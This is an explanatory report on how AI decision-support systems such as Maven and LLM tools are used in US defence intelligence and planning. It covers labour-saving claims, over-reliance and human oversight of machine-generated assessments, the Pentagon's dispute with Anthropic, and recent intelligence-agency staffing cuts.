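# Machine Intelligence in Place of Human Analysts in Defence Decision-Making, and the Risk of Over-Reliance

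## Analysts, staff officers and the software that assists them

Commanders and defence ministers seldom work from raw information about an adversary. Intelligence analysts gather reports and write judgements about what foreign forces have, where they are and what they may do next. Staff officers use these judgements and the orders their commander has received to draw up plans, and the commander chooses among them.

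A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally takes. *Stop Saying "AI"*, a 2026 paper on military uses of AI, traces such systems to the 1970s, when they relied heavily on intricate decision trees. Newer ones learn patterns from data, and many now include a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can summarise, draft, answer questions and propose plans. The US military's main decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, built largely by the company Palantir. A synthetic analysis is an assessment for which a machine has produced most of the reasoning or wording.

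These tools raise the questions of whether they are reducing the number of human analysts and whether senior leaders can still oversee what the machines produce. The answers depend on each other because the analysts an agency no longer employs are often the people who would have caught the machine's errors.

### One question, from collection to decision

Suppose an enemy armoured brigade has spent two weeks in woods thirty kilometres behind a river. The general commanding the division on the near bank wants to know whether the brigade is about to move.

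The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) divides the American intelligence process into planning and direction, collection, processing and exploitation, analysis and production, dissemination and integration, and evaluation and feedback. In practice these stages overlap. Drones and satellites are scarce, so somebody must first decide that the brigade matters more than other things the division would like to know about. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Insights and Best Practices Focus Paper* gives that job to the commander and the chiefs of operations and intelligence. Intelligence planners then break the question into smaller ones that can be answered with a sensor, which the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence* (2023) calls "essential elements of information". Examples are whether the bridging vehicles have left their sheds, whether fuel has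 come forward and whether the brigade's radio traffic has changed.

Collection managers assign drones, satellites, listening posts and human sources to these points. Imagery specialists mark the vehicles in the pictures and linguists translate the intercepts. The Air Force keeps this processing separate from analysis because a specialist who sees tanks rolling towards the river should send a warning at once, before anyone has weighed the sighting against the other evidence.

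The all-source analyst weighs reports from every kind of collection and writes a judgement for a decision-maker. The analyst groups each new item with related ones, rates how credible it and its source are, compares it with known facts and working assumptions, and decides what it means. In this case, a drone has filmed fuel trucks, an intercept mentions an exercise, and a local source reports that the soldiers' leave has been cancelled, all of which could fit either an attack or a drill. The analyst might write that a crossing within three days is likely, state how confident she is, and name the sighting that would change her mind. The intelligence chief briefs the general, who decides whether to bring his reserve forward tonight. Afterwards the general tells the analysts whether the answer was useful, and they adjust their work.

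Software has advanced furthest in the middle of this chain. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, describes drone video that machines increasingly search without a person watching every minute, and a National Security Agency programme that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts read only the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts. Data fusion comes next, merging reports from many sensors and sources into one picture of who and what is where. These tools appeal because there is so much material to process. According to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), one American brigade's intelligence section received more than 25,000 spot reports in a ten-day exercise, or about one every 35 seconds, and put all of them through AI.

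In Air Force doctrine, "fusion" covers the analyst's whole act of comparison, including the debate over rival hypotheses. The software term is narrower. A fused picture can show every fuel truck in the wood without explaining why the trucks are there. It can also mislead through circular reporting, which the doctrine warns about and which occurs when several agencies pass on the same item. A tool or a tired analyst that misses the common origin will count one intercept as three.

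LLMs help at the writing stage. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses them to summarise open-source material and to answer analysts' questions through a chatbot. The Cipher Brief's contributor also asserts that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, but does not say how many.

A projection tool is software that estimates what may happen next, by forecasting, simulation or a language model's reasoning. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts military decision support into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction, and asks commanders to be most sceptical about prediction. Weather forecasters have dense measurements and well-understood physics, yet their forecasts lose reliability after a week or so. People forecasting human decisions have neither advantage. Some uncertainty will remain however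 much data is collected. A thousand tosses can establish that a coin is fair but not how it will land next, and an enemy general may not yet have decided what to do. *AI for Military Decision Making*, a later version of the same framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that there are few records of actual war for a learning system to learn from. These limits do not make projection improper, since an analyst who says "likely" is also projecting, but a figure of "73 per cent" on a screen does not deserve extra trust because it is exact.

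### How a staff produces a plan

Commanders choose between courses of action (COAs), each a complete option for carrying out a mission. US Army staffs produce COAs through the military decision-making process. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) describes it as a systematic way for commanders and staffs to apply critical thinking and doctrine to a problem. The chapters of the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* follow its steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval, then writing the order.

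In a division, the work centres on a plans cell with nine authorised posts, including planners for manoeuvre, intelligence, artillery and supply. Harrell (2026) estimates in the army lessons-learned paper *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* that a properly manned cell can take a plan through every step in about two days.

In mission analysis, staff officers work out what higher headquarters has ordered, what the order implies, and what limits apply. For example, an order to seize a hill may imply securing the road to it. Meanwhile, the intelligence staff sets out what the enemy could do and which of those actions is most likely, as in the earlier example of the brigade in the woods.

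The planners then develop courses of action. They might defend along the river, let the brigade cross and counter-attack while the river is behind it, or strike the bridging equipment before it reaches the bank. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* requires, among other things, that courses of action differ from each other and that each address all the tasks, which makes it harder to offer a general one serious plan and two meant to be rejected.

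Officers then wargame each option against the enemy's probable moves and record where it fails. They use the results to prepare variations ("branches") and follow-on operations ("sequels"). Harrell reports that divisions often try to develop and wargame options in a single meeting, and that this fails because a wargame needs a finished option to test. The staff compares the surviving options against agreed criteria, and the commander approves one, alters it or sends the staff back to work. Every option depends on a forecast of what the enemy will do, so a bad forecast about the brigade can spoil all three.

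LLMs suit mission analysis because so much of it is text. In *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Thad Weist and Skyler Kepley, an instructor and a student at the US Army's staff college, describe how a two-student team built LLM agents for this work. The agents listed tasks, constraints and risks, drafted the mission statement and described the enemy's situation. They could describe a map overlay but not draw one. The brigade with the 25,000 spot reports also used LLMs for mission analysis and orders. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said it could send out a warning order (the early notice that lets subordinate units start planning) in under half an hour.

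Sources disagree about using AI to develop the options themselves. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, the South Korean defence researchers Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose such a system and hold that current AI can generate all possible courses of action (COAs) if it has data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. They illustrate the proposal with a simplified battalion attack on one hill and report no trial of it. Bell kept LLMs away from this step. "Large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space," he told reporters. This is one commander's judgement of chatbots trained on doctrine, made after one exercise, and it may not apply to tools of another design. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes one such tool, an experimental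 system named COA-GPT that generates and compares options and lets officers convey their intent by drawing on a shared map.

Bell saw a use for AI in testing options that people had written, and Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes a staff-college experiment with LLMs in wargaming. Park and colleagues would also have a simulation score each course of action for probability of success, expected damage and reliability, and give reasons for the scores. Where sensors have not found an enemy unit, a generative model would estimate its position from doctrine and terrain. The map would show that unit in dashed lines and observed units in solid ones. A general can read the map correctly only if every later copy, summary and briefing slide preserves that distinction.

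### Approving a target and choosing a plan

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways distinguish between the software's target recommendations and its ranked courses of action, and note that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons covers neither. They also call for different kinds of checking.

An officer approving a single target has to answer questions about one object, such as whether a vehicle under trees is really a bridge-layer, whether it is still there, who lives next door, and whether the law permits the strike. A mistake can kill people within minutes. But most of what the officer needs to know concerns the present, and an officer in doubt can ask for another drone pass or a lawyer's opinion.

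A choice among whole plans is harder to inspect. Each plan combines assumptions about terrain, supply, timing and the enemy's resolve, and staff cannot confirm many of these until the following week. Studying the software's ranking also will not reveal options it never generated, such as a withdrawal to higher ground. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) makes the related legal point that AI systems structure what decision-makers can anticipate, compare and justify in advance.

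Human staffs, too, have always chosen which options to show their commanders, and have always favoured some of them. But a general can ask a human planner which options she rejected and why. With a software-generated list, the general can find this out only if somebody kept the rejected options and can explain how they were scored. The choice of plan also determines which targets will later come up for approval.

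### Displacement, reliance and oversight

Displacement, the transfer of analysts' work to machines, should be counted separately for tasks, posts and entry-level jobs. For tasks, the consultancy Deloitte estimated in about 2019 that AI could save an all-source analyst as much as 364 hours a year, or more than 45 working days. At that rate, the time saved by five analysts adds up to roughly one full post, yet Deloitte expected no reduction in the workforce because, it argued, intelligence work never runs out. The savings figure came from a model and the workforce claim was a prediction, and neither was based on staffing data. An agency's budget decisions determine whether it cuts the fifth post or gives all five analysts more time to think.

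Entry-level jobs can disappear even if the total number of jobs stays the same. If software takes over the image labelling and first drafts that beginners used to do, an agency may keep its experienced staff but stop recruiting. The harm would appear years later as deskilling, which means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that gives people practice.

Over-reliance means following machine output more than its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. Suppose a tool counts vehicles correctly 95% of the time and reads enemy intentions correctly 60% of the time. An analyst who trusts both outputs as much as the vehicle count deserves is over-relying on the reading of intentions. Her reliance would be calibrated if her trust rose and fell with the tool's accuracy. A single bad outcome does not prove over-reliance, because good advice is sometimes wrong.

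People's trust in machine advice can be miscalibrated in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept wrong machine advice, usually called an error of commission, or to miss what the machine did not flag, an error of omission (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject correct machine advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the crew overrode the ship's combat system, which had identified the aircraft correctly.

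Meaningful oversight is review by a person with the time, information, skill and authority to detect an error and change the outcome. An article in The Cipher Brief describes, with approval, a hypothetical senior commander who asks an AI system for a current threat picture in the half hour before he meets a foreign counterpart. He has the authority he needs and time to read the assessment, but hardly any time to check it, so his oversight is only as good as the checking other people did beforehand.

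### What each kind of evidence could show

Accounts of systems in use can establish what the software does and how many hours it saves, but not whether the number of posts has changed. Staffing records count posts and recruits, but seldom give the reason for a cut. Theory suggests how over-reliance might arise and when a human check should help, and experiments can test whether people behave that way, though usually on simplified tasks. Judging how much reliance is warranted requires performance tests that compare machine assessments and plans with human ones. Surveys and interviews record what analysts and officers believe about their own habits. Case reports describe real failures, but give little indication of how often the same tools worked. Rules specify what review senior leaders are supposed to carry out, but do not show whether they do it.

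## Systems in use: how fusion and planning software works and how much labour it saves

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The fullest public description of the software is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a research institute in Washington. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, press reports, a book by Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents. Much of what outsiders know about Maven therefore comes from the company that sells it or the department that bought it.

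### From sensor to strike order

Maven takes in data feeds that include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Manson reported that US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 separate feeds in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Many of the sensors have their own data formats, so analysts used to consult several unconnected systems and sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places. Maven puts the material on a single map. For the brigade in the woods, the film of the fuel trucks, the intercept about an exercise and the local source's report could all appear at the same spot.

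Computer-vision models then search the video and satellite images for vehicles, buildings, weapons stores and other objects of interest. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the user sees yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Some of these detections come from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from imagery and maps. The agency took charge of Maven's imagery models in 2023 and feeds their output to several other military platforms.

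Analysts review the labels and confirm or correct them. CSIS calls this step quick and straightforward, and concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without losing rigour or judgement, but it cites no test of this. An analyst can confirm labels both quickly and well if nearly all of them are right, or if the wrong ones are obvious. How often either is true in the field is an open question. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, describes one encouraging case in which soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and had the developers improve it. Presumably they noticed because they still knew how to read the images themselves.

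When the user selects a detection, Maven lists the aircraft, missiles or other weapons that could hit it and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The software passes the strike request up the chain of command for approval. The user can then order the strike, watch the result through the same sensors and file the damage assessment. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

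Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes this sequence as going from a target to "a course of action" and then to a strike. He uses "course of action" much more narrowly than a staff planner would, since Maven's ranking matches one weapon to one target and leaves the rest of the mission unplanned. A demonstration of the ranking does not show how well Maven would compare defending along the river with counter-attacking behind it.

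The newest layer of Maven is LLMs, which Palantir connects to the system through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. One tool answers questions about uploaded documents, another lets a headquarters build assistants that draw on its own data, and a third lets users without programming skills create functions that run on an LLM. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that LLMs can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop possible courses of action. The last two tasks are the work of all-source analysts and planning staff, whereas the rest of Maven mostly finds, moves and displays information.

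### Functions in use and functions on show

The evidence is strongest for fusion, detection and the approval workflow. Probasco's research team watched soldiers and developers work with Maven at an exercise in June 2023, and Pentagon officials have since described its use in war. The public evidence for weapon ranking consists of the Pentagon's own demonstrations and a general statement by CSIS that features still in development in 2024 are now widely used in every service.

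*Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, published by TVN24, cites BBC sources who said that satellite and drone material went from Maven to Anthropic's model Claude and other LLMs, which helped identify possible targets. According to these sources, the same technology helped staff prepare one-page reports for their superiors. If the model wrote most of the wording, those pages were synthetic analyses. A senior officer who reads one page sees few of the detections behind it.

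There is much less evidence for course-of-action generation. In a demonstration Palantir published in 2023, an analyst questions an AI assistant about the battlefield, receives proposed courses of action and carries one forward in the same window. The demonstration illustrated functions the company then planned to build. A Palantir blog post of March 2026 describes software agents that turn drone detections into recommendations, and the company lists "AI-enabled deliberate planning" among Maven's basic capabilities. Batir's remarks are consistent with these descriptions, but they cover only what LLMs can do. CSIS names no headquarters that chose a plan from a list Maven had generated.

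Use of Maven has spread quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a deputy undersecretary of defence, James Mazol, who puts the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. In March, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, meaning a formal acquisition programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. These figures measure adoption rather than labour saved. The user totals include anyone with an account, such as a logistics clerk, and do not show how many analysts have lost their posts to the software.

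US allies are also buying Maven. Adamowski (2026) reports in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that NATO acquired a version in March 2025 and Poland signed a contract in November 2026. Some allies already use Maven to share intelligence with Washington. This saves the work of converting and releasing each item by hand, but it may weaken a traditional safeguard, which is that analysts in different countries can check a judgement by reaching it from separate evidence. Their agreement is much weaker confirmation if they have all read the same machine label on the same map.

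### What the labour figures compare

The published claims about Maven's productivity come from a handful of people, most of whom helped to build it, buy it or run it.

| Claim | Compared with | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people match the performance of a cell with more than 2,000 | The time-critical targeting cell of Operation Iraqi Freedom, the war that began in 2003 | Probasco, from research on the 18th Airborne Corps in 2023–2024 |
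| More than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran war, ten times what was possible before | No particular earlier operation | CSIS, without a named source |
| 13,000 targets struck in 38 days of the same war | Nothing | Stanley, reported by Harper |
| 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour | Nothing | NGA's director, reported by Tom's Hardware |
| Targeting ten times faster with computer vision, and a further five times faster with LLMs | Targeting without each tool | An anonymous NGA official in Manson's book, cited by CSIS |

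None of these figures comes with an error rate, which matters more as the pace rises. If analysts misidentified one target in twenty, they would make five mistakes a day at 100 targets and fifty at 1,000. A headquarters that became ten times faster would have to cut its error rate by 90% to keep the daily number of mistakes the same.

The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 is the most famous of the claims and the easiest to trace. Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, officials in the Pentagon's intelligence office and contractors who had worked on Maven. The team wanted to learn how the corps built the system, and deliberately left most details of its operation out of the published paper. The paper therefore says that the two cells matched in performance without defining the term, which might mean targets per hour, the time from first sighting to strike, or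 an experienced officer's impression of how smoothly things went.

The settings also differed. The cell in Iraq worked against a real enemy, while the corps was training in Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series that moves in stages from simulation to live fire at practice targets. Exercises are a sensible place to develop software, and the corps seems to have used them well, but an exercise has a limited number of surprises and nobody dies if a label is wrong. The claim has since been repeated well outside this context. CSIS quotes it as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, and Tom's Hardware repeats it in a sentence about Maven's current output. A reader who finds it in all three places is almost certainly seeing the same claim repeated, which is the circular reporting that Air Force doctrine warns analysts about.

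The figure of 20 covers only the targeting cell. It does not include the programmers at 21 or more companies who revised the software in 90-day cycles, or the people who labelled the images used to train the models. NGA alone planned to spend more than $700 million on data labelling, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Some of the old cell's work has therefore moved to contractors and labellers. This probably does not cancel the saving, since one company's software can serve many headquarters at once, but the ratio of one to a hundred applies only inside the cell, not to all the labour involved.

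The figures from the Iran war measure something different. CSIS writes that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first day, while Tom's Hardware, citing SpaceNews, writes that Maven made it possible to process 1,000 targets. These claims are not equivalent, because a staff can process a target and decide against striking it. Analysts had presumably listed some of the first day's targets before the war, in which case they did that work in earlier months.

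Stanley's total of 13,000 targets in 38 days is about 340 a day. If Maven can produce 1,000 recommendations an hour, it could produce a day's worth in about twenty minutes. Something other than the software must have limited the pace of the campaign, perhaps aircraft, munitions, human approval or the supply of targets worth hitting. Strike totals are therefore poor evidence of analysts' productivity unless we also know how many analysts worked on the targets, for how many hours, and how many targets they rejected.

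In 2024 army leaders told Probasco's team that they hoped firing units would make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. A cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. The 1,000 recommendations an hour that NGA's director described in 2026 are machine outputs, not decisions, so they do not show that the army has reached this goal.

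Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, gives a more modest and, I think, more believable account of where the time goes. He recalled that before such tools people spent about 3 per cent of their time analysing data and 97 per cent gathering it. These are round numbers recalled by the programme's founder, but if they are right, an analyst with a 40-hour week had little more than an hour for analysis. If software halved the time she spent gathering data, she would gain more than 19 hours. As with Deloitte's estimate, we cannot tell from the hours saved whether her agency kept all its analysts.

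The closest thing to a public claim about accuracy concerns the imagery models. NGA writes that its work on Maven has helped improve the models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no figures, test conditions or error rates. The agency has launched a pilot programme to accredit such models against a common standard, which should eventually help. Even an excellent result would cover only how well the models identify objects, not the judgements that analysts or LLMs draw from those objects.

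### Intelligence that no person has touched

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told a conference in Washington that the agency was circulating intelligence products for which machines had done all the work, including sending them out. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that each carries a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Whitworth believed that NGA was the first American intelligence agency to use such a label routinely.

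The label includes a matrix showing which steps a machine performed, for example whether it interpreted the image or only distributed the result. Software fills in the matrix from information attached to the product. Whitworth wanted combatant commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know this so that they could judge the risk and ask further questions.

Labelling machine-made assessments helps oversight, because a reader who does not know that a machine made an assessment has no reason to ask how it was checked. The label Whitworth described shows what the machine did, but not how often it gets that kind of thing wrong, which the reader also needs to know. The label can also get lost when an officer copies a finding into a briefing slide, as can the dashed map lines that Park and colleagues propose.

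Whitworth did not present the products as a replacement for people. He said the agency was not worried about AI replacing jobs, and he wanted its most experienced analysts to coach the models. He also said that in targeting, warning and navigation safety a model may need to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check". That rule is sensible, but it is in tension with promoting products on the basis that no person handled them. A fully automated report of a new building at a port carries little risk, but a report that missiles have left their garrison is a warning, and by Whitworth's own standard a person should check it first.

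NGA expects the volume of geospatial data to roughly triple over five to ten years, and it is modernising its analysts' production software on that assumption. If the number of analysts stays the same, each must either ignore more of the data or rely on machines to analyse more of it. The agency could then become far more dependent on machine analysis without cutting any posts.

### Chatbots for the whole department

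Most American defence staff will use a simpler form of AI than Maven. GenAI.mil is a web portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for more than three million military members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model available on it, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified material. The Pentagon expects staff to use ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms. The CIA's OSIRIS is closer to intelligence work, but its open-source material likewise leaves out the secret reports that an all-source analyst has to weigh.

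Evidence on how much labour GenAI.mil saves is anecdotal so far. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, a twelvefold difference. The official was complaining that GenAI.mil delivered nothing like the same gain because it could not reach an email inbox or build agents. The estimate compares a good commercial tool with restricted office computers, so it partly reflects the limits of those computers.

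Another official had forbidden staff to bring in any product they had not run through AI at least once. The rule was meant to make people learn the tools, and it may well do so. If it becomes a habit, however, it makes oversight harder, because a manager who never sees a draft written without AI loses the easiest way to tell whether AI is improving the work or only smoothing the prose.

### Dependence on one supplier

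Until 2026 Maven's LLM tools ran on Claude. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put a model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would offer Claude there through its own platform. During contract renegotiations, the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop terms that barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products.

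The Pentagon argues that defence software must be available for every lawful purpose, and that a supplier able to build restrictions into a model could stop it from working when the military needs it. Anthropic calls its designation as a supply chain risk "unprecedented and unlawful" and argues that the government was retaliating against it. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for the company. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applying a different law, upheld the designation by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the department had reasonable grounds to fear that the company would alter Claude to block authorised work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic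 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

In October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its decision before finding reasons for it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

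The dispute has shown how hard it is to remove a model from a system that people use every day. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake, and would have been one even without the dispute. He told reporters in September that all of the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". But sources in a BBC report, reprinted by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, said that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the department had still been using it in operations against Iran about a week before the Pentagon announced, in early October, that it had stopped. Michael had an interest in presenting the change as finished, and many of the BBC's sources were anonymous, so it is hard to tell who is right. Both accounts put the end of the department's use well past Hegseth's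 deadline.

Palantir describes its software as model-agnostic, meaning customers can replace one LLM with another. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at CSET, drew the opposite lesson from the delay and told the BBC that these models "are not just plug and play". When a model is replaced, analysts must also relearn how far to trust it. After a year with one LLM, they know where it tends to go wrong; it may, for example, overstate the certainty of a single intercept or confuse two units with similar names. A new model will make different mistakes. Michael reported that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. His comparison covered preference and speed, but an officer relying on the new model's summaries would also want to know how often it is wrong.

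## Staffing records: how far analysts have been replaced

American intelligence agencies have lost thousands of staff since January 2025, while adopting the software described above. The officials who ordered the cuts gave reasons other than automation, and most of what is known about how people left also suggests that automation was not the cause.

### The cuts, agency by agency

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the other American intelligence agencies and advises the president. According to CBS News' *Gabbard cutting Director of National Intelligence staff by roughly 40%*, it had about 2,000 employees in February 2025 and 1,500 by mid-August, when its director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced she would cut it to about 1,300. She called the office "bloated and inefficient" and said abuse of power was rife in the intelligence agencies. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard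 green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* adds that she abolished two groups she accused of pushing "partisan priorities", and that officials expected the plan to save $700 million a year. Neither report mentions AI as a reason for the cuts.

More cuts followed in 2026. Reuters' *U.S. intelligence employees brace for cuts under new director* reports that President Trump wanted a smaller office because it held "a lot of people" who "shouldn't be there". Bill Pulte, a housing regulator whom Trump made acting director in June, carried out five rounds of cuts in under six weeks. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* reports that in the first round he dismissed six people and sent 45 back to the agencies that had lent them. On 28 July he announced the fifth, claiming "an approximately 30% Staff Reduction from Weeks Ago" in a post that The Daily Wire reproduces.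 *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that he did not disclose how many people it affected. If Pulte was counting from Gabbard's 1,300, about 900 people remained, but The Record notes that the number of ODNI staff is classified.

Totals like these exaggerate the loss of analysts, because much of ODNI's workforce is on loan from other agencies. When a CIA analyst returns to the CIA, ODNI's count falls by one but the total number of analysts in the country stays the same. Data that the administration gave Congress in July showed about 200 departures since 1 June, most of them people who had returned to their home agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*.

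The same article describes a smaller loss that matters more for oversight. About 20 people left or lost their places on the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies. They included the senior officers who oversaw analysis of Russia, China and Europe. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the CIA had already stopped contributing to some of the council's assessments because of a feud with ODNI. Software did not cause these losses, but they leave a president with fewer people to ask whether the agencies agree about an adversary.

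In November the new ODNI director, Jay Clayton, was asking some former staff to come back, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026), which cites NBC News. So far he has concentrated on those whom Pulte and Gabbard had returned to other agencies.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, lost around 2,000 people in 2025, according to three unnamed sources in Nextgov's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say*. The agency dismissed some civilian employees, while others left voluntarily or took "deferred resignation", agreeing to leave early and draw their salary for a set period. A State of Maryland document put the NSA's civilian and military workforce at around 39,000 in 2024, so the loss was about 5%. Nextgov attributes it to the administration's pressure to shrink the government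 and remove alleged bloat and politicisation, and does not mention AI. The agency declined to comment.

The CIA's losses look similar in proportion. It had about 22,000 employees at the start of 2025, and estimates of how many have left since range from several hundred to more than a thousand, according to a Washington Post report summarised in MDZ's *Éxodo en la CIA*. The administration had told Congress in May 2025 that it would cut about 1,200 posts over several years through voluntary retirement and tighter hiring. The stated reasons again do not include AI. Jovem Pan's *Onda de demissões atinge a CIA, principal agência de inteligência dos EUA* reports that the CIA says it is concentrating people on the administration's priorities and making room for new leaders.

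NGA, the imagery agency that supplies Maven's detection models, also lost staff in the government-wide efficiency drive of 2025 and is now hiring again. Its website lists about 14,500 civilian, military and contract employees, but the number who left is not publicly known, according to Defense One's *Want to join NGA?* (2026).

Much better data exist for the Defense Department as a whole. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, shows that the department's civilian workforce fell by 10.7%, from 778,188 at the end of 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026. These figures don't separate analysts from other civilians, such as accountants and mechanics, and they exclude troops and contractors. The 22 departments and agencies that supplied full data shrank by 11.3% overall, and the Department of Education shrank by 45.6%. Defence's decline was therefore typical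 of a year when presidential directives ordered agencies across the government to cut staff.

### Did software take the posts?

An agency can cut analyst posts for political or budgetary reasons and then buy software to cope, or it can cut them because software already does the work. It can also keep its analysts and give them different work as software takes over tasks they used to do. Staffing records should look different in each case.

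| What happened | What the records should show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Posts cut for other reasons, software brought in to cover | Losses in offices with and without the software, followed by backlogs and new tools | Political and budgetary reasons for the cuts, but no measure of how much work software has since covered |
| Posts cut because software did the work | Software in use first, then more output per analyst, then losses concentrated in the offices that use it | No such reason in the official explanations for the cuts |
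| Analysts moved to other work | A steady number of posts, with fewer hours spent on searching, labelling and drafting | Officials' statements that this is the aim, without figures for hours |

The way people left is the best evidence that software did not replace them. Across the agencies that GAO studied, 83% of those who left in 2025 retired or resigned, including the roughly one-third of all leavers who took deferred resignation. An agency that pays volunteers to leave cannot select the people whose work a machine can do. It may keep a linguist whose intercepts software now translates and lose its only specialist on a particular missile force.

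Government agencies can abolish posts through a procedure called a reduction in force, on grounds of reorganisation, reduced funding or reduced workload. If software had taken over the analysts' work, some of the cuts should have been reductions in force. These accounted for only about 2% of departures, and nearly all of those were from the departments of Education, Health and Human Services, and State.

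These figures cannot rule out replacement through unfilled vacancies. When an analyst retires, a manager may leave the post vacant because a tool now covers the work. The personnel system would record an ordinary retirement, and the reason for not refilling the post would appear, if anywhere, in a budget request that outsiders never see.

The CIA also seems to have lost experienced staff, whereas software would be more likely to displace beginners than people close to retirement. So many people left that the agency's retirement office fell months behind with pensions. Some of those waiting had written classified reports on international crises, according to Canal 26's *La CIA enfrenta una salida masiva de personal y crece la preocupación* (2026).

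The timing also makes it doubtful that AI replaced the staff who left. Spy agencies began offering deferred resignation in February 2025, and under the government-wide scheme most participants had to leave by 30 September. The Pentagon did not open its chatbot portal until December. The CIA produced its first AI-generated intelligence report sometime in 2025, so such reports are unlikely to have already replaced a thousand people. However, older tools for translation and image search were in use well before the cuts and may have made some losses easier to absorb.

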